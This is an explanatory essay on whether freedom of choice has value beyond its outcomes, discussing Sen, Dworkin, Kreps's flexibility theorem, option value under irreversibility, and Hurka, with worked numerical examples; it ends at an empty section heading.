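# Does freedom of choice matter apart from the outcomes it makes possible?

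## What is at stake when an unused option disappears

Freedom of choice is the freedom to decide among several things one could do or be. Hardly anyone denies that it is useful, since people who can choose are more likely to get what they want. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether it matters beyond that. Some hold that a set of alternatives is valuable only for what it leads to. Others hold that having alternatives is good in itself, or good whatever the alternatives are, or something people owe one another. In *Freedom of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1987) traces the idea that free choice is central to a good life back to Aristotle, though most of the detailed argument about its value dates from the last few decades.

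A woman finishing school can train as a nurse, an engineer, a teacher or a ship's officer, and she is certain she prefers nursing. Before she applies, the ministry that runs the colleges withdraws every place except the one in nursing. She enrols without ever learning of this and becomes a nurse, as she would have anyway. The disagreement is over whether she has lost anything.

In standard consumer theory, losing an unused option does not make a person worse off. Sen observes that a shopper whose affordable purchases shrink to the single basket she would have bought counts as exactly as well off as before. Many people will resist that conclusion, but this may be because unused options can still affect outcomes. At eighteen the woman cannot be sure that she will like nursing, and ten years on she might have wished to retrain. If so, the ministry has taken away a fallback, and even someone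 who cares only about how her life turns out has reason to mind. To test whether options matter apart from outcomes, we have to suppose that she would never have wanted the other three, whatever happened. The cleanest version of the case removes only dominated options, meaning those that are worse than another available option in every circumstance considered, so that no change in wages or health would have made them the sensible choice.

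By any ordinary count, she has fewer options than before, even though her choice has not changed. Sen calls it a non sequitur to infer from her unchanged choice that her freedom is also unchanged. How much freedom a person has is a separate question from how much that freedom matters to her well-being, and both are separate from whether the ministry acted rightly. The dispute is about whether losing an unused option matters.

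### Options and overall freedom

An option, or specific freedom, is one thing that a person is free to do or be, such as training as an engineer. Her option set is all the options open to her at a given time, and her overall freedom is how much freedom that set contains. The political philosopher Ian Carter (1995) draws this distinction between being free to do a certain thing and having a certain amount of freedom in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Freedom*. The ministry removed three specific freedoms and so presumably lowered the woman's overall freedom as well.

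It is hard to say how much freedom a person loses when an unused option disappears. The simplest measure counts options, but the count depends on what one treats as a single option. Schmidt (2023) points out in *The Freedom of Future People* that two wine cellars give a person more freedom than two bottles of wine, although each set has two members. It also matters which options a person can combine. In a case that Boccacci (2023) retells in *Domination and Freedom*, a highwayman who demands "your money or your life" leaves his victim free to keep either but not both. In an interview, *Grounding Equal Freedom* (2021), Carter insists that whether someone is free to do a thing does not depend on whether doing it is valuable.

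Some authors hold that only obstacles imposed by other people limit freedom. In Sen's example, a hungry worker whom nobody has kept from seeking better pay has suffered no violation of freedom in this sense. Others, including Schmidt, say freedom also requires the ability to act. The philosopher Matthew Kramer uses both ideas, according to *You have every right to get angry* (Times Higher Education, 2004). In his theory, a person is free to do only what she is able to do, and unfree to do only what she could have done if other people had not prevented her.

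### Two distinctions that people run together

Something can have both instrumental value, as a means to something else, and intrinsic value, as an end. The freedom to choose goods may therefore have intrinsic value even if it also raises living standards. Sen finds both kinds of argument for freedom on the political right and left. Milton Friedman defended markets chiefly for what he called "the fecundity of freedom", while James Buchanan offered a non-instrumental case for liberties and democratic rights. The socialist economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner justified individual freedoms by their effects on income and utility, while Karl Marx treated free activity as an end. As Boccacci notes, someone can regard freedom as good in itself without giving it priority, and may prefer a just distribution of goods to more freedom.

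The other distinction is between the specific and non-specific value of a liberty. Garnett, in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, defines specific value as the value a liberty has as the liberty to do some particular thing, such as crossing the street, and non-specific value as the value it has simply as a liberty. Carter introduced the term "non-specific", and Kramer calls the same thing content-independent value. Isaiah Berlin's example, which Boccacci repeats, is a people struggling against its oppressors without any particular action it wants to perform once free.

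The specific value of a freedom is easy to confuse with the value of the act it permits. A non-smoker may think smoking is a bad habit and have no wish to smoke, but still value being free to smoke because she wants the decision to be hers. This value is specific because it attaches to the freedom to smoke and might not attach to others, such as the freedom to keep one's children out of school.

Writers sometimes treat the two distinctions as one. In *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, Cote (2021) asks whether freedom matters only because it enables people to pursue specific ends or is also valuable in itself, and later explains non-specific value as the value that freedom has in itself. This leaves out the possibility that freedom might be valuable as a means, regardless of which options it contains. The omission matters because Cote concludes that more freedom is always better, other things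 equal, only if freedom has value in itself. Someone who thinks freedom is useful whatever the options also has a reason to want more of it.

The table below combines the distinctions and adds a row for constitutive value, the value a thing has as part of something valuable. Most of the examples follow Boccacci.

| | Specific value (being free to do this particular thing) | Non-specific value (freedom whatever the options are) |
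|---|---|---|
| **Instrumental** (as a means) | A smoker values being free to smoke because smoking gives her pleasure. | A person who cannot foresee her own tastes values having many options, since any of them might prove useful. |
| **Intrinsic** (as an end) | Someone without a religion regards the freedom to worship as good for its own sake, and thinks nothing of the kind about the freedom to choose between brands of soap. | Of two sets that contain the same favourite, the set with ten options seems better than the set with two. |
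| **Constitutive** (as a part) | Freedom of speech is part of being a free citizen. | Having a certain degree of freedom, whatever it consists of, is part of self-respect. |

The sets of two and ten come from the philosopher Thomas Hurka. They restate the nurse's case and are ambiguous in the same way, because a person may prefer the set of ten in case she stops liking her favourite. The worship example is also disputable, but because philosophers have not settled whether freedom's intrinsic value depends on what one is free to do.

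Money is the easiest example of non-specific instrumental value, the least familiar entry in the table. Hardly anyone wants money for its own sake. People want it for things they already have in mind, such as the Mozart recordings or bars of chocolate in the comparison Schmidt quotes from Carter, but also for whatever they turn out to desire. Refusing to give up a thousand pounds is no less sensible when you can't name the purchase you would have to forgo. So we can value something as a means without adding up the purposes we can name today.

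Boccacci suggests that even a person who sees no point in smoking might one day go through a time so stressful that cigarettes are her only comfort, so the freedom to smoke is of some slight use to her now. Garnett describes alternatives as a kind of insurance against being wrong about what is best.

It is unclear how far valuing unused options departs from caring only about outcomes. If a person could list every desire she might come to have and assign each a probability, she could work out what her extra options were worth in expected results. For a decision she can postpone, part of that worth would be option value, the expected gain from deciding later, with better information, rather than now. Most people have no such list, so the number or variety of their options has to substitute for a calculation that nobody can carry out.

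Freedom has constitutive value when it is part of something valuable, rather than a means to it or an end in itself. A train ticket is a means to a journey, which one could in principle make without it. Freedom of speech is part of the status of a free citizen, so a person who loses it also loses that status, but its constitutive value still comes from the value of the status. Philosophers disagree about which goods include freedom as a part. Carter holds that a degree of freedom is part of self-respect. Martin van Hees replies, on Boccacci's account of the exchange, that the link is causal at best, since a person whom a dictator has punished for a just deed may be wholly unfree and still have reason to respect herself. If van Hees is right, freedom's value in the self-respect example is instrumental.

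### Four positions on the case

- **The outcome-only view.** An option set is worth no more than the outcomes it leads to or those one may expect from it, so the nurse has lost nothing unless her prospects are worse.
- **Non-specific instrumental value.** Options are worth having as means whatever they are, so she has lost something useful even if nobody can say what she would have used it for.
- **Intrinsic value.** Having options is good as an end, so she has lost something even if she would never have wanted the other courses.
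- **Respect-based value.** Freedom is something owed to persons, as distinct from a good to be increased, so the ministry may have wronged her even if it left her no worse off.

Some authors call respect-based value "deontic." It gives people reason not to interfere with one another, even when interfering would leave the other person with more options. Schmidt distinguishes it from what he calls telic value, which gives people reason to promote freedom.

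A person can accept several of these positions together. The outcome-only view rules out intrinsic value, but it concerns what an option set is worth, so someone could accept it and still think that ministries should leave citizens' choices alone.

### A generation in place of a person

Suppose the people of one century choose a single form of government for the whole world and make the choice irreversible. The people of the next century live contentedly under that government and would have chosen it over every alternative. Have their predecessors taken anything from them?

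This case has the same structure as the nurse's, but it is harder to judge for three reasons. First, a generation is made up of many people, so to say that it would have picked this government can only mean that most of its members would have, or that some shared procedure would have produced that result. The minority who wanted a different government have still lost an option they would have chosen. Second, the people who remove the other options know far less about their successors than a ministry knows about its applicants. Schmidt infers from how fast societies have changed over the last two hundred years that future people are likely to want very different lives from those of people today. Third, people who grow up with a single form of government may endorse it because they have known no other, so their contentment is poor evidence of what they would have chosen from a wider set.

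A lock-in is a state in which an institution, value or distribution of power becomes very hard to change for a long time. Advanced AI might make lock-in much easier to achieve. Schmidt discusses the possibility that an authoritarian leader with a superintelligent AI could entrench a regime far beyond the country's borders and even beyond the leader's lifetime. All four positions give reasons to oppose that.

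A benign lock-in makes permanent a good arrangement that later generations would have chosen for themselves. If only outcomes matter, there is nothing to regret in this, and waiting is worthwhile only for the better results that a later decision might bring. But if having options is good in itself, or is owed to later generations, then even an excellent arrangement deprives them of something, and the people who make it permanent need a reason strong enough to outweigh that loss. Waiting also has drawbacks, since it delays the benefits and gives someone with worse intentions time to act first. How much delay and risk people alive now should accept depends partly on how much an option is worth to those who would never have used it.

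## The view that options matter only through outcomes, to the mid-1980s

Consumer theory treats the loss of an unused option as costless because of the way economists value an option set. Let S be the set, x any option in it, and u(x) a number for how good x is in the eyes of the person choosing. Then:

V(S) = max u(x), over all x in S

A set of options is worth as much as the best option in it. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, calls this the indirect utility approach. Suppose that nursing is worth 10 to the woman finishing school, engineering 8, teaching 6 and a career at sea 3. The four together are worth 10, and so is nursing alone, so the ministry can withdraw the other three without changing the value of the set. If it withdrew only nursing, she would choose engineering and lose 2.

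Two further consequences of the rule matter for what came later. Adding options can never make a set worse, since the person can ignore them. Combining two sets never produces a set better than both, since the best option in the combined set was already in one of them.

Economists had not always thought about freedom this way. Sen quotes John Hicks as saying that for Adam Smith and his followers, the efficiency of free markets was only "a secondary support" for economic freedom. According to Hicks, economists largely forgot the other arguments for it over the nineteenth century. Sen came to see this neglect as a mistake.

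The best-element rule is narrower than the outcome-only view because it assumes that the person already knows how good each option is for her. Someone can care only about outcomes without assuming this.

### Not knowing what people will want

Foster describes a graduate, Jill, who is undecided whether to teach or become a civil engineer. Like the nurse who might later want to retrain, she has a reason to keep her options open that concerns only how her life will turn out.

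Tjalling Koopmans (1964) made this point about planning over time in *On Flexibility of Future Preference*. Economists usually modelled a planner as ranking complete programmes of consumption for every future date and picking one at the start. Koopmans thought this ignored the wish to leave some decisions until later, when people know more about what they want. He suggested treating the present decision as a choice among option sets, followed by a later choice from the chosen set. In the same year, Burton Weisbrod introduced the term "option value" for what people would pay to keep something like a national park open in case they ever wanted to visit.

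An example shows how the gain arises. A society can commit its successors to path A, commit them to path B, or leave both open. The successors will be of type 1 or type 2, and nobody yet knows which. Path A is worth 10 to type 1 and 4 to type 2. Path B is worth 5 to type 1 and 9 to type 2. If both paths stay open, the successors learn their type before choosing, so type 1 takes path A and type 2 takes path B.

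At even odds, committing to A is worth half of 10 plus half of 4, which is 7. Committing to B is worth half of 5 plus half of 9, which is also 7. Keeping both is worth half of 10 plus half of 9, or 9.5, because each type gets its favourite. The difference of 2.5 is the option value. It shrinks as the successors' type becomes easier to predict:

| Chance of type 1 | Commit to A | Commit to B | Keep both | Gain over the better commitment |
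|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 7 | 9.5 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 8.8 | 5.8 | 9.8 | 1 |
| 90% | 9.4 | 5.4 | 9.9 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

When type 1 is the likelier type and has probability p, keeping path B available gains 5(1 − p) over committing to A. Type 2 would lose 5 by getting A instead of B, and 1 − p is the probability of type 2. The value of keeping B is therefore proportional to the chance that someone will want to use it. When p = 1, the best-element rule applies again and keeping B adds nothing.

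If we add a path C, worth 3 to both types, it is a dominated option, since each type does better on both A and B. It adds nothing, whatever the odds, because no successor of either type would take it. The answer was the same in the nurse's case, which involved no uncertainty.

Other paths can be worthless in this sense without being dominated. Suppose path D is worth 8 to both types. Type 1 prefers D to B and type 2 prefers D to A, so neither A nor B dominates it. If the society had to commit at even odds, D would be the best choice, at 8 against 7 for the next best. But if A and B both stay open, D adds nothing, since type 1 will take A and type 2 will take B. D also reduces the value of flexibility, since keeping every path open now gains only 1.5 over the best commitment, down from 2.5.

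These gains depend on the successors learning something about their type before they choose. If they had to pick a path without knowing their type, having both would be worth 7, the same as having one. With a signal that was right 80% of the time, having both would be worth 8.5 at even odds, so an imperfect signal gives them part of the gain.

The gain also depends on odds that the people deciding now have to estimate. Schmidt (2025), in *Do we have too much choice?*, cites psychological research by Quoidbach and colleagues (2013) finding that people typically underestimate how much they will change. Suppose a society is 90% sure that its successors will be of type 1 when the evidence supports only even odds. It will value keeping B open at 0.5 and refuse to give up 1 to do so, although keeping B open is really worth 2.5. A defender of the outcome-only view can therefore think that most people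 keep too few options open.

### Decisions that nobody can undo

Two papers of 1974 applied this reasoning to public investment. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether a planner should develop a natural area or preserve it. Preserving the area leaves both options open to later generations, whereas development often cannot be undone. They argued that if the planner will later learn more about the costs and benefits, the case for developing now has to be stronger than a comparison of expected benefits would suggest, because the lost option is part of the cost of development.

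Claude Henry reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. He called a decision irreversible if it greatly reduces, for a long time, the variety of choices available later. Analysts often simplify an uncertain problem by treating each unknown quantity as if it were certain to equal its average. Henry showed that this shortcut leads them to make irreversible decisions too readily.

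Paths A and B illustrate the error. Suppose that committing to A today brings an extra benefit of 1, because construction can start early. An analyst who works only with averages values each path at 7 and concludes that the society should commit to A for a total of 8. Waiting would have been worth 9.5, so committing today makes sense only if the early benefit exceeds 2.5. Any losses from waiting count against it. A delay that reduces the payoff by 1 is worthwhile as long as the chance of type 1 is below 80%.

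These results hold even when people are indifferent to risk. The calculations above use plain expected values, and Arrow and Fisher showed that their adjustment applies to a risk-neutral planner. But the results do require that information arrives while people wait. Sometimes people can learn whether an option is good only by starting on it. A society that will never discover its successors' type without trying A has less reason to hold back, and may have reason to try A on a small scale.

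For Arrow, Fisher and Henry, then, an unused option has value before the decision because someone might use it, but it has none once the uncertainty is gone and people have chosen the other path. Similarly, a household that never had a fire was right to buy fire insurance, but it has no further use for the expired policy.

### Kreps's theorem

Arrow, Fisher and Henry started from known possibilities with probabilities attached. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), David Kreps started instead from how a person ranks option sets, and asked what conditions the ranking must meet for us to describe her as uncertain about her own future tastes.

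Kreps dropped one consequence of the best-element rule, that combining two sets never produces a set better than the better of the two. In the example, {A} and {B} are each worth 7 at even odds and {A, B} is worth 9.5, so anyone who values flexibility will violate this condition. He replaced it with two axioms, which apply to a person who can rank all the non-empty sets she can form from a finite list of options. Her ranking must also be consistent, so that if she ranks one set above a second and the second above a third, she ranks the first above the third.

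- **Preference for flexibility.** If S contains everything in S′, then S is at least as good as S′.
- **Redundancy carries over.** If adding the options in S′ to S makes S no better, then adding them to any larger set that contains S makes no difference either.

The second axiom, which is less obvious, is that if C adds nothing to {A}, it also adds nothing to {A, B}. If C adds nothing to {A}, then A must be at least as good as C under every taste the person might come to have, and putting B on the list cannot change that. A person breaks the axiom if she finds an option useless in a short list but useful in a longer one that contains everything in the short list.

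Kreps proved that a ranking satisfies both axioms if and only if we can represent it by a formula of this kind:

V(S) = Σₜ max U(x, t), with the maximum over all x in S

Here t is a possible future taste, and U(x, t) is how good option x would be for someone with that taste, weighted by how much the taste counts now. To value a set, we find the best option in it for each possible taste and add up the values of U. If there is only one possible taste, this reduces to the best-element rule.

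If the two types are equally likely, the weighted values are 5 and 2 for path A and 2.5 and 4.5 for path B. The set {A, B} is worth 5 + 4.5 = 9.5, as before. Path C has weighted values of 1.5 and 1.5, which are not the largest for either type, so adding it to the set doesn't change the set's value.

The weights in this formula cannot be separated from the values. A term of 5 for type 1 might mean an even chance of something worth 10, or a one-in-four chance of something worth 20. The person would rank every set the same way in both cases, so we cannot infer from her ranking how likely she thinks each taste is. We cannot even infer which future tastes she has in mind, since different collections of tastes can generate the same ranking. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, largely removed the ambiguity about tastes by modelling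 agents who rank sets of lotteries over options rather than sets of options. These rankings contain enough information to identify an essentially unique set of possible future preferences.

The theorem shows that a person who obeys the axioms ranks sets as if she were unsure of her future tastes. Economists can therefore read the formula as an account of uncertainty, but the theorem does not establish that uncertainty is why anyone wants more options. Someone who was sure of her future tastes and simply liked having more options could produce a ranking of the same form, and even a bare count of options satisfies both axioms. So when people pay for flexibility, we cannot infer either that they care only about outcomes or that they value freedom for itself.

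### Dworkin's challenge to "more is better"

Kreps's first axiom, like the best-element rule, assumes that extra options do no harm. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin challenged that assumption in his 1982 essay *Is More Choice Better than Less?* At the time, philosophers and lawyers were borrowing economists' methods, and this assumption with them, to settle normative questions in areas such as accident law and criminal justice.

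Dworkin rejected a simple argument, which class notes from Pomona College summarise well. According to this argument, an extra option makes you better off if you want it and no worse off if you don't, because you can decline it. Dworkin replied that declining an option may not return you to where you were before you had it.

His clearest example is prenatal testing. Once doctors could detect Down's syndrome in a fetus and parents could lawfully end the pregnancy, having a child with the condition became something parents had decided, or at least decided not to prevent, rather than something that happened to them. They may now have to justify it to relatives, strangers and themselves. Refusing the test does not restore their earlier position, because others can hold them responsible for refusing too. They may therefore be worse off for having had the choice, even if they have the same child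 they would have had without it.

The Pomona class added its own examples. A liberal college policy on alcohol may expose students to pressure to drink that a stricter policy would have spared them. One teacher suggested that birth control and abortion made women responsible for deciding whether to have a child conceived outside marriage, which reduced the pressure on men to marry and so made women worse off. The notes leave open whether women's welfare did decline. In both examples the harm comes from how other people respond to the new option, so an individual cannot avoid it by declining the option. Similarly, in bargaining, a night cashier who cannot open the safe is a less attractive target for robbers than one who can.

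Choosing also takes effort. Véliz and colleagues (2019), in *Sugar, Taxes, & Choice*, cite Dworkin to support the claim that more choice need not mean more autonomy. They imagine a supermarket that adds a hundred brands of biscuit to the shelf. A shopper who keeps buying her usual brand out of habit has gained nothing and now takes longer to find it. There is also evidence that unwanted options can distort what people choose. *Conservation outreach that acknowledges human contributions to climate change does not inhibit action by U.S. farmers* (2021) describes the decoy effect, in which adding an option clearly inferior to one already on offer can change a person's decision. If successors were open to that kind of influence, path C might not be harmless.

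Dworkin extended the point to John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls asked which principles people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. He argued that they would want the most extensive liberty compatible with the same liberty for everyone, since they need not use any liberty they turned out not to want. Dworkin objected that everyone else would have the liberty too, as Green (2012) explains in *Dworkin on choice*. A person who would never pollute a river can still object to others being free to do so. This is a good argument against Rawls's reasoning, but it is about options that other people acquire, so it has less bearing on whether the nurse is better off with four courses than with one.

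### Does Dworkin's argument support the outcome-only view?

Dworkin's examples show that more options can leave a person worse off overall, but not that having options has no value in itself. Freedom could be like pleasure, which may be good in itself even though some pleasures do more harm than good. Suppose the choice that prenatal testing gives parents is worth 1 in itself, and the burden of responsibility that comes with it is worth −3. The parents would be better off without the choice, even though it has some intrinsic value. To refute the intrinsic view, Dworkin would need a case in which an extra option brings no benefits or harms and is plainly worth nothing. Prenatal testing is not such a case, because the example is meant to show the harm a choice can bring.

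Schmidt relies on the same distinction when he defends the expansion of choice. He lists Dworkin among theorists who endorse, or seem to assume, what he calls the Sufficiency View. On this view, increasing choice is an important goal only up to a level close to what well-off citizens of rich liberal countries have now. Schmidt rejects the view but accepts that more choice is not always better all things considered. He notes that both sides would welcome a new treatment for vertigo, because that option has specific value. They disagree about whether choice also has non-specific value, and listing harmful or useful options does not settle that question.

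Dworkin's cases also create a difficulty for the best-element rule. The parents have the same child whether or not a test exists, but they are worse off when it does. So the value of an option must depend partly on what else was available, and we have to write u(x, S) instead of u(x). A defender of the outcome-only view can accept this and say that having a child after declining a test is a different outcome from having the same child when there was no test. Effort, blame and social pressure all happen to people, so a full description of the outcome should include them.

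But if the description of an outcome can include the alternatives, it is hard to see why it should include only their drawbacks. If being answerable for a decision can make the result worse for the parents, having decided freely might make another result better for someone else. Someone who thinks choosing is valuable in itself can add that value to u(x, S). Without a limit on what counts as part of an outcome, the formula can reproduce any ranking of option sets, and the claim that only outcomes matter no longer rules anything out. Defenders of the outcome-only view need a reason to count the burden of choosing but not its value, and Dworkin's examples do not provide one.

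Keith Dowding came closer to arguing directly for the outcome-only view ten years later, in *Choice* (1992). He held that increasing choice has little intrinsic value and that what is good about markets has little to do with choice. He would value choice in itself only in the sense that deciding helps us discover our preferences. That seems to be a benefit of choosing, so someone who cares only about outcomes can accept it. It also adds something to the example of the two paths, where the successors learn their type by waiting. If people find out what they want partly by having to decide, a society that commits to A may prevent its successors from ever finding out that they would have preferred B.

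Dworkin did not hold that only outcomes matter. He thought that being recognised as a creature capable of making choices has intrinsic value, but that the choices themselves do not. He tied this recognition to being a person and a moral equal. It is close to what people owe one another on respect-based views, and it does not grow with the number of options, so a person could have it fully with four courses of study open to her or with forty.

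On this account, the reason for removing an option can matter more than how many remain. In one version of Foster's story about Jill, she prefers engineering but becomes a teacher because her society bars her from most occupations, including engineering, that it considers unsuitable for women. Foster adds that even if Jill had ended up in the job she would have chosen freely, the flaw in the process might change our evaluation of the result. Similarly, if the ministry closed three courses because officials thought women should not be trusted with the decision, it treated the nurse as incapable of deciding for herself, even though she had always wanted to be a nurse, whereas it did not treat her that way if it closed them because it had run out of money.

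## Sen's case that choosing has value of its own, 1985 to 2001

Dworkin valued being recognised as someone capable of choosing, but not the choices themselves. Sen argued that choosing has value too. He developed the idea in 1985, in his book *Commodities and Capabilities* and his Dewey Lectures, and returned to it in his 1987 lecture on freedom of choice.

The example of the shopper who can afford only the basket she would have bought anyway comes from that lecture. In consumer theory, she loses nothing when her budget set, the range of baskets she can afford, shrinks to that one basket. Sen finds this understandable if having choices has no intrinsic importance, but he thinks economists have taken for granted that it has none.

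Sen separates how much freedom the shopper has from how important it is to her well-being and from whether other people act rightly. A critic could therefore answer that her freedom has shrunk but her life is no worse, and that a government which emptied the shops on purpose still did wrong. Sen's arguments for the intrinsic value of choosing concern her well-being, so if they succeed, the shopper herself has lost something, whatever we think of the government.

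### Capability sets

Sen thinks the budget set is the wrong option set to look at, because goods are only means and people differ in what they can do with them. Two people may own identical bicycles, but if a disability prevents one of them from riding, they are not equally free to move about. Satisfaction is also a poor guide, since someone who has come to terms with a disability may be content and still unable to go where she likes.

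Sen therefore describes a person's options in terms of "functionings", the things she does or is, such as being well nourished or taking part in the life of the community. Her capability set contains every combination of functionings that she could achieve. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach*, he introduced the idea of capability in his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?*. If freedom matters only as a means, a capability set is worth exactly as much as the combination the person picks from it, but two people who live in the same way may have sets of different worth if freedom also matters in itself.

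Sen's evidence from developing countries shows how hard it is to tell these views apart. In 1984 South Africa had an income per head of $2,340 and a life expectancy of 54 years, while Sri Lanka had $360 and 70 years. Sen treats life expectancy as an indicator of the freedom to live long, arguing that nearly everyone who can live longer chooses to. That is reasonable, but it means the freedom and the achievement rise together, so the figures cannot show whether the freedom has any value beyond the extra years.

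Political freedom raises the same difficulty. Indira Gandhi's government called an election to legitimise emergency rule and lost, which Sen cites as evidence that even the poorest people care about political liberty. But he also argues that a free press and opposition parties helped India avoid famine after independence, whereas China's controlled press kept quiet during the famine of 1958–61, which killed about 16 to 30 million people. Indian voters therefore had good reason to want their liberties back even if they cared only about outcomes.

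### Two ways of counting the choice

To separate the two views, we need a case in which a person loses options but still achieves the same things. Sen describes what she loses in two ways.

One way to give choosing value of its own is to treat it as a functioning. Aristotle thought that animals act voluntarily but do not choose, and that this is part of what distinguishes human beings from them. If choosing is a valuable part of a human life, it belongs on the list of things a person does, alongside eating well and moving about. Suppose nursing is worth 10 to the woman finishing school, and choosing her course is worth a further 1. She gets 11 if she chooses nursing from several courses, and 10 if it is the only course the ministry leaves open to her.

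The other is to include the alternatives in the description of what she does. Sen calls functionings described this way "refined". Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving for lack of food both go without eating, but only the first could have eaten. Sen writes x/S for choosing x from the set S. If S shrinks to a set T that still contains x, the person may still choose x, but she now achieves x/T instead of x/S. In the nurse's case, nursing might be worth 11 when chosen from four courses and 10 when it is the only course.

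Sen regards the difference between the two methods as mostly one of form, and they give the same numbers here. But they can give different results when the ministry withdraws only some of the courses. If it withdraws teaching and the career at sea, the woman still chooses between nursing and engineering. Her option set has shrunk, so x/S has changed, but she has not lost the functioning of choosing. Even when only nursing is left, she could decline to enrol, so she arguably still makes a choice. Sen says that both the existence and the extent of choice matter. Treating choosing as a functioning explains why its existence might matter, but we would need a further reason to think that choosing from four courses is better than choosing from two.

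### The newspaper reader

The notation x/S undermines a rule that economists commonly use to define consistent choice, which Sen calls Property α. The rule requires a person who chooses x from S to also choose x from any subset T that still contains x. Someone who picks fish from a menu of fish, chicken and lamb should still pick fish when the lamb runs out.

Property α follows from the rule that a person chooses the best element of a set. If each option has a fixed value and x is the best option in a set S, then x is also the best option in any subset of S that includes it. So if a person violates Property α, and she is neither confused nor indifferent between her options, the value of x to her must depend on what else is available.

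Sen's example is a man who reads *The Times* when he could read any newspaper or none. The government then orders everyone to read only *The Times*. He may respond by reading a banned paper or, if he cannot get one, by reading nothing. If he reads nothing, he chooses no paper over *The Times*, although he chose *The Times* over no paper when other papers were also available. This violates Property α, but his behaviour makes sense.

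If we describe his options in the refined way, the violation disappears, because reading *The Times* by choice and reading it under the ban now count as different options. But then no refined option ever appears in two different sets, so the rule can never apply and, as Sen puts it, "demands nothing at all". Economists who want to use Property α as a test of rationality therefore have to decide, on grounds other than the rule itself, which features to include in the description of an option.

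The example shows that alternatives can affect the value of what a person chooses. It is weaker evidence that having alternatives is good, because the reader seems to be objecting to the ban. If the other papers had gone bankrupt, he would probably have kept reading *The Times*, even though his options would have been the same. This difference is lost in the notation, since T contains the same two options, *The Times* and no paper, in both cases. He cares why the other papers disappeared, which fits respect-based value better than the idea that a larger option set is good in itself.

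Testing choices against Property α also cannot reveal the loss Sen is most interested in. The nurse chooses nursing whether she has four courses to choose from, three, two or only one, so she never violates the property. She would behave the same way whether or not the other courses had any value for her.

### What is left to dispute?

Someone who holds the outcome-only view can accept all of these examples. Sen himself says that once we describe functionings in the refined way, we can value a capability set by the element the person chooses from it. This is the best-element rule applied to longer descriptions of the elements. As with prenatal testing, the disagreement disappears once the outcome can include the alternatives.

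The disagreement returns if both sides describe outcomes more narrowly, including everything that happens to people and everything they do, feel and believe, but not what they could have done instead. Sen's view implies that two outcomes that are identical in this narrow sense can differ in value because one person had alternatives and the other did not. The outcome-only view rules nothing out unless it implies that they cannot.

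Comparing fasting with starving does not settle the question, because they differ in more than whether the person could eat. A starving person usually wants to eat and fears what will happen if she cannot, while someone who fasts has a purpose and expects to stop. To isolate the effect of having alternatives, suppose a woman in a remote house fasts for three days, believing her larder is full. On the first evening a leak ruins all the food. She finishes the fast as planned without opening the larder, and learns about the leak only when a neighbour arrives with breakfast.

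Her hunger, resolve and beliefs were the same as they would have been with a full larder. In Sen's terms, she was no longer fasting during her last two days, because she could not have eaten. Yet her self-denial seems just as admirable, since she believed she was giving something up. If so, much of the value of fasting comes from the person's motives and beliefs, which the narrow description already includes. The leak did put her at risk, because she might have changed her mind, but that risk also matters to someone who cares only about outcomes.

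A defender of Sen can still argue that she lost something. A person who believes her friends are loyal may be worse off if they are not, even if she never finds out, and the same might be true of a person who falsely believes she has alternatives. This position is coherent, but it assumes that real alternatives matter apart from their effects and from what people believe about them, which Sen's opponents reject. The contrast between fasting and starving is persuasive largely because the two differ in motive and experience, so it gives this assumption little independent support.

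### Does fasting need every option or only one?

Even if the woman lost something when her food spoiled, she would not necessarily have lost something if some other option had disappeared. Her fast required the option of eating, but not the option of going to the theatre or becoming a ship's officer. Having ten dishes available instead of one good meal would not have made it more of a fast, except perhaps by increasing the temptation.

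So the example supports the specific value of being free to eat, and it suggests that this value is constitutive. The option of eating is part of what makes going hungry a fast, so the option has this value only if fasting is valuable. Other acts also get their character from a particular alternative. A juror shows integrity by turning down a bribe only if someone has offered her one, and a vow of poverty means more when the person who takes it could have been rich.

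These alternatives also have to be attractive. As Sen writes, "Self-denial is not possible when there is nothing to sacrifice." A larder full of rotten food would not have helped the woman to fast. Dominated options are the least likely to matter on this account, because a person gives up little by refusing them. The cleanest version of the nurse's case removes these options, so the fasting example gives us no reason to object to their removal.

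Sen does not seem to have wanted to conclude that every option matters, whatever it is. Pettit (2001) notes in *Capability and Freedom* that Sen argued in later work that the value of being free to choose between two things depends on how one values the things themselves. The broader conclusion needs a different argument.

### Hurka on rejecting alternatives

Thomas Hurka's argument in *Why Value Autonomy?* (1987) starts from the idea that agency, the ability to shape the world through one's intentions, is good in itself. Suppose one person chooses an act from ten options, and another does the same thing when it is her only option. Both bring about the act, but the first person also prevents nine other things from happening by rejecting them. She has determined more facts about the world, so she has exercised more agency.

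On this argument, each of the nurse's four courses counts. When all four are open, she decides to be a nurse and also decides not to be an engineer, a teacher or a ship's officer. When the ministry withdraws the other three, it makes those three decisions for her. This is the missing reason for thinking that choosing from four courses is better than choosing from two. The argument also gives dominated options some value, since a person can reject a bad option as well as a good one.

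Hurka's argument also explains why it might matter whether the alternatives were real. If a woman flips a switch just as someone in another room turns on the lamp, she may believe that she lit the room, but she did not. Similarly, the nurse who never hears of the ministry's decision may believe that she turned down engineering, though she had no place to turn down. If agency means affecting the world rather than feeling that one does, the nurse has less of it than she thinks.

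If every rejected option adds to a person's agency, then a shopper who walks past a hundred brands of biscuit exercises more agency than someone who chooses between two careers. To avoid this conclusion, we have to weight the options by how important they are or how much they differ from one another. But then an option's value depends on what it is, and a dominated option that resembles another may add almost nothing.

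The other difficulty is that rejecting something seems to require having thought about it. A woman who has never heard of careers at sea does not reject one when she applies to train as a nurse. If agency requires intention, the ministry can withdraw the places for ship's officers without reducing the agency she would have exercised. Hurka could reply that she intends to turn down everything else, known or unknown, when she picks nursing, but then it is hard to see how each additional option makes her choice a greater achievement. His argument works best for options a person has considered and takes seriously, so it covers fewer unused options than it first appears.

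### Cohen's charge that Sen overvalues activity

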